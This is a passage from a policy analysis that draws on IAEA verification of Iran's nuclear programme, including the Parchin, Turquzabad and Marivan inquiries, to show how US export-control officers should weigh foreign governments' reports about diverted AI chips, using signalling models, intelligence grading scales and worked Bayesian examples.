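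When the IAEA's head finally entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was not there. Iranian technicians took the samples under an arrangement that the IAEA said let it confirm where the samples came from and track them afterwards. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. They did contain two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, which the agency considered too few to indicate the use of nuclear material.

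The samples therefore weakened Iran's explanation but did not confirm the accusation. New satellite images supported the report that a cylinder was at the site in 2000, but did not show what Iran had used it for. The agency said that the work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

Inspectors also visited two workshops that, according to the alleged studies documents, had made parts for the missile project. Both existed and had the features and equipment described. This shows that whoever wrote the documents knew the workshops, but it is weaker evidence that they made missile parts. Curveball also knew places where no one found a weapons plant.

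Some earlier suspicions had weakened. The green-salt process was technically poor compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. An apparent shortage of 19.8 kilograms of uranium at a laboratory turned out to be within the margin of error. The agency also corrected the location of a large explosives experiment. In 2011 it had written that Iran carried out the experiment in the region of Marivan, a town near the Iraqi border. It now said that the experiment took place elsewhere, at a site called "Marivan". Iran had offered in 2014 to let inspectors visit the border region. If they had gone, they would have found nothing, which would have seemed to discredit the agency's report even though only the location was wrong.

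The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. It found that some activities took place afterwards, but saw no credible signs of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and saw no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material for it. The IAEA's board adopted a resolution on the assessment that month and closed its inquiry.

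### The archive and the warehouse at Turquzabad

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took what Israel described as Iran's archive of its nuclear weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive in April and said it held 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Iran called it a fabrication. Researchers whom Israel allowed to study parts of the archive said it included fuller versions of papers the IAEA already had. This overlap somewhat supports the earlier documents, although both collections came from Iran's adversaries.

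In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. He said Iran had stored nuclear equipment there and recently removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material, and he urged the IAEA to inspect the site. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that it took no information at face value and would not let others tell it how to work.

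Inspectors took samples in February 2019 at Turquzabad, a site Iran had never declared. That November, the IAEA reported that the samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found low-enriched particles containing uranium-236, and slightly depleted particles. The agency said these resembled particles it had found on imported centrifuge parts in Iran during its 2003–2005 work.

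The particles changed the legal position as well as the evidence, because Iran's safeguards agreement required it to explain undeclared uranium, however the IAEA had learned where to look. A document about a warhead had only given the agency a reason to ask questions. But particles on a cloth could not confirm Netanyahu's claim that 15 kilograms had been there.

The IAEA investigated three other sites connected with the earlier programme. Iran refused access to two of them, Varamin and Marivan, for about seven months in 2020. It argued that it was not obliged to answer the allegations because they concerned past activities and were based on fabricated information. It let inspectors in after the IAEA's board called on it to cooperate.

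| Site | What the IAEA suspected | What its own work found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or equipment | Several kinds of uranium particles | It denied storing nuclear material and later suggested sabotage |
| Varamin | A small uranium-processing plant, demolished in 2004 | Processed uranium particles | The plant had made sodium sulphate |
| Marivan | Explosives tests in 2003 | Processed uranium particles, some of them depleted | Another country had operated a mine there decades earlier |
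| Lavisan-Shian | Work on an undeclared disc of uranium metal | No samples from the original buildings, which Iran had razed | It denied the work |

In 2023 the IAEA accepted that the mine was a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan, though it still believed that Iran had tested explosives there. Its earlier judgement about Lavisan-Shian did not hold up well. In September 2005 it had described Iran's account of why the city authorities razed the site as "coherent and consistent", but such an account could still omit what the buildings were for.

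Iran's suggestion of sabotage is hard to dismiss outright. Israeli agents had just taken half a ton of paper from a guarded warehouse in Tehran, and planting contamination would have required carrying only a few cloths. But a saboteur would have needed several kinds of uranium, including types that matched the old centrifuge contamination. Satellite images also showed containers leaving the site in 2018, before inspectors arrived. Iran could have made its case by showing inspectors what the containers held and where they had gone, but it did not.

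In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It said Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, and that the agency did not know where those items were. These conclusions went well beyond its 2015 assessment. Israel had supplied the lead to Turquzabad, but the IAEA's own samples allowed it to say that uranium had been there.

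A working rule emerged from the three episodes. Inspectors can use another state's information to decide where to look and what to ask, but they should base a finding about nuclear material on something the agency measured itself. The rule gives less protection for weapons work without uranium, where the IAEA often had nothing to measure and its conclusions still depended heavily on documents from governments.

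### Who gets to direct the inspectors

The rule does not stop governments from influencing which countries come under scrutiny. This influence is the main complaint against the IAEA's "state-level approach", its method of planning inspections for a country as a whole.

Under the older method, the number of inspections depended mainly on how many nuclear facilities a country had declared and how much material they held. Inspectors therefore made many visits to a country with many reactors, even if nothing about it caused concern, but did not visit secret plants. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared programme, partly at sites next to buildings they had regularly inspected.

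Under the state-level approach, IAEA staff first work out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb. It might remove enriched uranium from a declared plant, for example, or build a secret one and feed it with undeclared ore. Staff estimate how long each route would take, decide what they would need to detect on it, and choose inspections to match. They revise the plan as they learn more. In its account of its work in 2011, the IAEA described a continuous evaluation that "integrates and assesses all safeguards relevant information", which includes what other governments send.

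Russia objected to this most persistently from 2012, and several other governments shared parts of its concern. Russia argued that the approach made judgements subjective, would let a few states with large intelligence services steer inspections towards their rivals, and meant that a government accused by an anonymous source could not defend itself properly. It wanted the agency to base its conclusions on what inspectors found and to be open about where its other information came from.

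The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, replied in papers to the board in 2013 and 2014. It said the approach gave it no new legal powers and that it would plan inspections using objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and record of cooperation, rather than political ones. Staff would check information from third parties and compare it with other evidence, and the country would have a chance to explain any inconsistency. The agency's statute invites members to supply information they consider helpful. The board had considered such information before, in 1993, when it looked at American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. By then, the agency's own plutonium measurements had contradicted North Korea's declaration.

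The IAEA's own sampling is a good safeguard against false accusations, at least where there is something to sample. If a government falsely claims that a building stored uranium, swipe samples from the building should show no trace of it. Sampling is a weaker safeguard against selective reporting. Suppose a government knows of ten suspicious buildings, five in a rival's country and five in an ally's, and reports only the first five. Every report may be true and every sample sound, but the IAEA will still have a lopsided picture. Israel's role adds to this concern, because Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not have to open its own nuclear sites to the same inspections.

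Ignoring member states' reports would not remove the bias. Before Israel named it, the warehouse at Turquzabad was one of thousands in Tehran, and when inspectors chose for themselves where to look at Parchin in 2005, they missed the relevant building. The IAEA can reduce the bias by looking for its own leads in satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. It can also ask a government that reports on its rivals what it knows about its friends, though it cannot make that government answer.

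Russia's demand for openness about sources conflicts with the third-party rule. The IAEA could more easily insist that a state supplying documents let the accused country see usable copies, with identifying details removed, before the agency relies on them in a public finding. With that requirement, Iran could still have called the alleged studies forged, but it would have had less excuse for not answering them page by page.

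### After the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation. By late 2025 inspectors had returned to several undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*.

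A second war began on 28 February 2026 and reportedly brought new strikes on nuclear sites. In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, and the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. That November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

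The most worrying material is uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that this figure is not a current inventory and that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked.

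On 15 November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. He said the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). An inspector's description of a collapsed hall would be useful to the air forces that bombed it, whatever the IAEA intended. The IAEA could offer to leave descriptions of the damage out of its reports and publish only what it learned about the uranium.

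Until its inspectors get in, the IAEA can monitor the sites only by satellite. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Satellite images can support that statement, because they would show the trucks and cranes needed to rebuild a plant. They are much less useful for finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium, which would fit in containers small enough for a car. If a government now tells the IAEA that Iran has moved the stock to a particular tunnel, inspectors will not be able to take a sample there.

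## How much a partner's report should change a judgement

A licensing officer at BIS often has to decide on a company's next shipment before anyone has inspected the last one. Suppose a data centre in Johor wants 2,000 more AI chips, and BIS suspects it sent some of its earlier chips to China. The officer asks the Malaysian government, which replies that it has found no evidence of diversion. How much this should reassure the officer depends on whether Malaysia would have given the same answer if the chips had gone to China. A chip maker's compliance team has the same problem when a customer's government vouches for the customer.

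### What a host gains or loses by finding diversion

A host government's interests do not all point the same way.

| What is at stake | Reason to keep quiet | Reason to report diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Lenders and tenants may leave once a case becomes public | Honest investors want to know that the country will keep receiving chips |
| Supply of chips | Washington may tighten licensing for the whole country | Washington may tighten it further if it discovers a case the host hid |
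| Sovereignty | The host may seem to be enforcing foreign law | A host that investigates for itself has a better argument for keeping US officers out |
| Relations with China | Beijing may resent a case against a Chinese customer | The host may want to limit Chinese influence over its industry |
| Relations with the United States | An admission is embarrassing | An admission shows good faith |

The officer has to work out which incentives matter in the country concerned, and to which offices. A customs service gets credit for a seizure, while an investment ministry may lose a tenant. The two may answer the same question differently, so he should note which office wrote the reply. If the prime minister chairs the company, as in Humain's case, the officer should expect less candour from every office.

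A statement that hurts the government making it deserves more weight than one that helps it. Malaysia had little to gain by fabricating its report that customs officers had seized smuggled servers. Israel wanted the IAEA to investigate Iran, so its claim alone was not enough to establish what had been in the Turquzabad warehouse.

### Statements that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender can say anything, and the two want somewhat different actions. In this model, once each side allows for the other's motives, the sender reports only a broad category. Under further assumptions, the reports are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

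Suppose the host government knows what percentage of a data centre's chips is missing, while BIS knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. BIS wants to cut future supply by the missing percentage, but the host wants a cut 10 points smaller. If BIS believed exact figures, a host that knew 60 percent were missing would say 50. BIS would start adding 10, so the host would say 40, and soon BIS could learn nothing from exact figures.

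A host can still report honestly if it chooses between two broad answers, "some are missing" for anything up to 70 percent and "most are missing" for anything above it. BIS would respond with the average for the category, a cut of 35 percent for the first answer or 85 percent for the second. A host with exactly 70 percent missing wants a cut of 60 percent, which is 25 points from either. A host with less missing does better with the first answer and a host with more does better with the second, so neither has a reason to lie.

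If the host wanted a cut only 2 points smaller than BIS did, it could credibly report in as many as five categories. If it wanted a cut 25 or more points smaller, BIS could learn nothing from its report. "No evidence found" is probably a very broad category, covering both full racks and a fair number of empty ones.

In the model, lying carries no penalty. In practice, a host that BIS catches lying will find it harder to persuade BIS next time, and an official who signs a false certificate may lose his job. The officer should therefore prefer a signed statement with dates and serial numbers to a general assurance, even if he cannot check the details today, because somebody may be able to check them later.

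### When silence is informative

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied cases where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. For example, a data centre might have a reliable count of its chips and be free to show it or keep it private.

Suppose five data centres have 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent of their chips, and BIS assumes that any centre that doesn't report its count has the average for all the centres that don't. That average starts at 90 percent, so the centres with 100 and 95 percent would report their counts to get better treatment. The average for the other three is 85 percent, so the centre with 90 percent would report too. The average would then fall to 82.5 percent, so the centre with 85 percent would also report. Only the centre with 80 percent has no reason to report,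 and BIS can infer its count from the fact that it didn't.

This reasoning fails if the officer doesn't know whether the count exists, because a government that never counted the chips has nothing to show. It also fails if disclosure would harm the government for other reasons. Pakistan's enrichment plants held military secrets, so its decision to keep them closed was weak evidence about the particles found in Iran. Finally, the reasoning fails if the evidence is easy to fake, as serial-number labels are.

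A host may withhold even favourable evidence, because proving that every chip is in place would also show Washington how much the host's economy depends on American supplies, which could weaken its position in negotiations. Silence is most informative when the officer knows that the host has the evidence, could share it with little effort or risk, and would benefit from sharing it if it were favourable.

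Officials can also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed favourable information and held back unfavourable information, as predicted. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. A licensing officer gets little such feedback because he rarely learns where a missing chip went.

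### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence services have long had a way of writing down how far they trust a report. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted, gives the source a letter and the information a number. These are the labels in Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*:

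| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An analyst is supposed to choose the two grades separately. A usually reliable source may pass on an improbable story (B5), and an unreliable one may say something that is probably true (E2). Separate grades might have helped with Curveball. Defense HUMINT had not judged his honesty, so the accurate reliability grade for him was F, however plausible his story was.

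In practice, people find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Samet describes an army field exercise, studied by Baker, McKendry and Mace, in which 87 percent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources should be right more often. But if three reports in four get the same grade, a reader can't use it to choose between them in most cases.

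Training did not solve the problem. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the course's answers about 15 percent of the time on the source and 49 percent on the information. A flow chart meant to guide the decision made no difference.

Samet gave 37 army captains a series of written tasks, and only about a quarter treated the two grades as independent. Each captain was fairly consistent about what probability a grade stood for, but the captains differed widely from one another. An officer who writes "probably true" therefore cannot know what probability his reader will assign to it. Samet had also excluded 12 other officers who gave some incoherent answers, so his results may understate the confusion. However, the captains saw only the grades, and a real report would have given them more information.

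The top grade for information, a 1, has another weakness. Samet asked what should happen if a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable item. The reports about uranium from Niger could have earned a 1 this way.

For export controls, grading a whole government with a single letter would also be too crude. Malaysia's police may be reliable about what their officers seized but less reliable about a company linked to the prime minister's family. Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number, the chance that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. To get that number, the officer needs a way to combine the report with what he already believed.

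### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how much a report should change a judgement. It requires three numbers: the chance of diversion as estimated before the report arrives, the chance of receiving this report if there was diversion, and the chance of receiving it if there was not. The figures below are invented to show how the method works.

Suppose there are 1,000 data centres like the one in Johor, and 200 of them (20 percent) have diverted chips. The partner would say "no evidence found" about 70 percent of those 200, because it often fails to look, fails to find anything or prefers not to tell. It would say the same about 98 percent of the 800 honest ones. That makes 140 reassuring replies about diverters and 784 about honest centres. The chance that a centre with such a reply has diverted chips is:

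140 ÷ (140 + 784) ≈ 15 percent

The reply lowers the estimated chance of diversion only from 20 to about 15 percent. The table compares the reply with two other things the officer might learn.

| What the officer learns | How often he would learn it if chips were diverted | How often if they were not | Chance of diversion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner found no evidence | 70 percent | 98 percent | About 15 percent |
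| A random check found every chip it looked for | 5 percent | 100 percent | About 1 percent |
| The partner admits that chips were diverted | 30 percent | 2 percent | About 79 percent |

The random check is much more reassuring because a diverter would rarely pass it. If 5 percent of the chips were missing, 59 random checks would all come back clean only about 5 percent of the time. If the company chose which 59 chips to show, a clean result would leave the chance of diversion at 20 percent. The admission is strong evidence because a partner would seldom make a damaging admission by mistake.

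### Which numbers matter most

The officer's starting estimate has a large effect on the result.

| Chance of diversion beforehand | After "no evidence found" | After a clean random check | After an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4 percent | 0.3 percent | 44 percent |
| 20 percent | 15 percent | 1 percent | 79 percent |
| 50 percent | 42 percent | 5 percent | 94 percent |

Two officers who trust the partner equally can reach different conclusions because they started with different suspicions. Each should write down a starting estimate, with reasons, before reading the partner's report. If an officer's suspicion came from an earlier tip from the same partner, he should not count that tip again when the partner repeats it.

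The effect of a reassuring report depends mostly on how often the partner would give it even if goods had been diverted. If that rate were 20 percent instead of 70, "no evidence found" would lower the chance of diversion to about 5 percent instead of 15. The rate at which the partner would give the same report if there had been no diversion, 98 percent, matters little here. If it were 90 percent and the first rate stayed at 70, the chance of diversion would rise only from 15 to 16 percent.

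False reports matter much more for an admission. If the partner wrongly reported diversion at 10 percent of honest centres instead of 2 percent, its admission would raise the chance of diversion to only 43 percent. The partner could make such false reports to please Washington, or because one of its ministers wanted to hurt a business rival.

It helps to break the 70 percent down. In this example, the partner reports 30 percent of real diversions. Suppose it looks in the right place 75 percent of the time, finds the gap in 80 percent of those searches and reports half of what it finds:

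0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.30

If the partner always looked in the right place but was no more candid, "no evidence found" would lower the chance of diversion to about 13 percent. If it searched no better but reported everything it found, the figure would be about 9 percent. With these numbers, the officer should work on the partner's willingness to share before offering to train its inspectors. If the partner is honest but rarely visits data centres, he should offer the training first.

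Suppose three governments now report that the centre diverted chips, and each report is as strong as the partner's admission. The chance of diversion rises to about 99.9 percent if the reports are independent, but stays at 79 percent if all three repeat one source. The officer will rarely know whether the reports share a source, and even a small chance that they do makes a large difference. If he thought beforehand that this chance was one in ten, the three reports would raise his estimate of diversion to only about 87 percent. This is because three independent mistakes are so unlikely that, if the reports are wrong, they almost certainly share a source.

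Silence can be assessed in the same way. Suppose a host would show BIS a clean count if it had one and would otherwise say nothing. Silence then raises the chance of diversion from 20 to 33 percent if half of all honest data centres have such a count, and to 83 percent if 95 percent of them do. So before drawing any conclusion from a partner's silence, the officer should find out whether anybody has counted the chips.

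Random checks can also produce false alarms. In the earlier example of unrecorded repairs, an honest centre had a 23 percent chance of showing a gap. At that rate, finding a gap would raise the chance of diversion to only about 51 percent.

None of these percentages will be exact, and an officer should not present "15 percent" as if somebody had measured it. He can try a high and a low figure for each one and see whether his decision changes. He can then ask the partner about the percentages that change the decision and stop arguing about the rest.

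### Questions for the partner

Most of the useful questions are about how the partner reached its conclusion.

| Question | What the answer helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Which buildings and records did you examine, and for which dates? | Whether the search covered the place and time that matter |
| What would you have seen if the chips had left? | The chance that the search would have missed a diversion |
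| Who chose the machines you examined? | Whether the company could have hidden a gap |
| Did you look for any export of the chips, or only for breaches of your own law? | Whether a lawful export could lie behind "no evidence" |
| Did your own people collect this evidence? | Whether it may repeat another government's report |
| Which records exist that you cannot share, and why? | How much to read into silence |
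| May we repeat part of the check? | Whether the officer has to rely on the partner's word |

A partner can say yes or no when asked whether it collected the evidence itself, without naming an informant or breaking the third-party rule. A yes does not guarantee that the evidence is independent, but if the answer is no, the officer should not count the report as new evidence until he knows more.

A partner's refusal to answer is also worth recording, along with the reason. A partner may withhold an informant's name simply to protect him, but it is harder to think of a good reason for withholding the month its officers visited a warehouse.

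A chip maker can ask its customer most of these questions, and the customer's landlord some of them. It usually has no right to question a foreign ministry, but its delivery records can show whether the ministry was looking for the right number of machines.

### Choosing a response

The officer does not need to be certain before he acts. He has to compare the harm from the two mistakes he could make. If *M* is the harm from supplying a company that diverts the chips and *F* is the harm from refusing an honest one, refusing is better when the chance of diversion is higher than:

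*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose he puts the harm from supplying a diverter at 100 points and the harm from refusing an honest company at 20. Refusing is then better if the chance of diversion is above about 17 percent. His initial estimate is 20 percent, so he should refuse. The partner's report of "no evidence found" lowers the estimate to 15 percent, so he should now supply, even though the report is weak evidence. A host that knew roughly where the threshold was would be tempted to report "no evidence found" in every close case, which would make the report even weaker evidence.

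At 15 percent, supplying the company has an expected loss of 15 points and refusing it has an expected loss of 17. He would do better to get a random check first and refuse only if it finds a diversion, which lowers the expected loss to 0.75 points, plus the cost of the check. A joint check with the host's officials would therefore be worth up to about 14 points, if the inspectors choose the sample.

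Other responses cost an honest company more or less, so they require different amounts of evidence.

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost to an honest company |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The reply does not explain how the partner searched | A short delay |
| Seek a joint check | The chips can be examined and the result could change the decision | Staff time, and a pause in deliveries |
| Add licence conditions | The risk is modest and BIS could detect a breach | Reporting and inspection costs |
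| Stop supply | The risk is too high, or nobody will allow a check | Lost business, which can resume |
| List the firm | There is strong evidence of diversion, or a long refusal of access | Suppliers, lenders and landlords may leave |

The officer need not go through these in order. If a truck is due to leave on Friday, he can hold the delivery while he asks questions. He should usually seek a count before a listing is published, because once the company is listed, its landlord may evict it and scatter the machines, as may happen with Speedmatrix. But if every week of waiting lets more chips arrive, the delay could do more harm than the count is worth.

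A chip maker can take every step except listing, using contract terms where BIS would use licence conditions. Its legal duties may require it to stop before its own cost comparison would. US rules count awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so a company with an estimate of 79 percent in its files would find it hard to argue that it did not know.

Stopping supply also does nothing to reduce the harm from chips already shipped. *M* should therefore include only the harm that future deliveries could do, which may be small if the company has no more orders. Punishing past diversion may still deter other companies, but BIS should justify the punishment as deterrence.

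### False accusations, missed diversions and less candid partners

The two mistakes differ in how easily BIS can correct them. It cannot recover chips that reach a military laboratory in China, or model weights that have been copied. A wrongly listed company can come off the list, as 26 Chinese firms on the Unverified List did in December 2022. But by then the company may have lost its loans and its building, and the host government may be less willing to help with the next case.

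The 2022 policy penalizes a company even if its government blocked the end-use check, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out, so BIS should make clear what it knows when it publishes the reason for a listing. When BIS put 31 Chinese firms on the Unverified List that October, it wrote in the Federal Register (2022) that it could not complete checks "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control". A bank reading that could not tell whether the firm or the ministry had refused the visit. BIS could publish who refused without revealing any intelligence.

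Penalties can also change what partners report. Suppose Washington responds to an admission by tightening licences for the whole country, and the partner then admits to 10 percent of diversions instead of 30. BIS would hear about far fewer cases, and the partner's reassurances would be less useful. Even if false reports of diversion fell from 2 to 1 percent, "no evidence found" would lower the chance of diversion only from 20 to a little under 19 percent.

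A host that has found a diversion faces the same kind of calculation as a Gulf government tempted to allow one. If Washington would discover one hidden case in five, the host does better to keep quiet unless the penalty for hiding a case is more than five times the loss from admitting it. Washington can widen the gap between the two by restricting only the company when the host reports a diversion, and restricting the country when it finds that the host concealed one. Independent checks also help.

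Even with this, the host government can still choose not to check, and Malaysia's customs service may already be tempted not to. BIS could reduce that temptation by rewarding countries for checking, whatever they find. For example, it could offer faster licensing to countries that carry out an agreed number of random counts and share all the results.

If an admission cancelled every penalty, a host could let a company profit from diversion for two years and report it only once the chips were gone. Washington should therefore give full credit only if the host reports promptly, stops further shipments and hands over the chips' serial numbers. A host that reports late should still be treated better than one that never reports, or it will have no reason to report.
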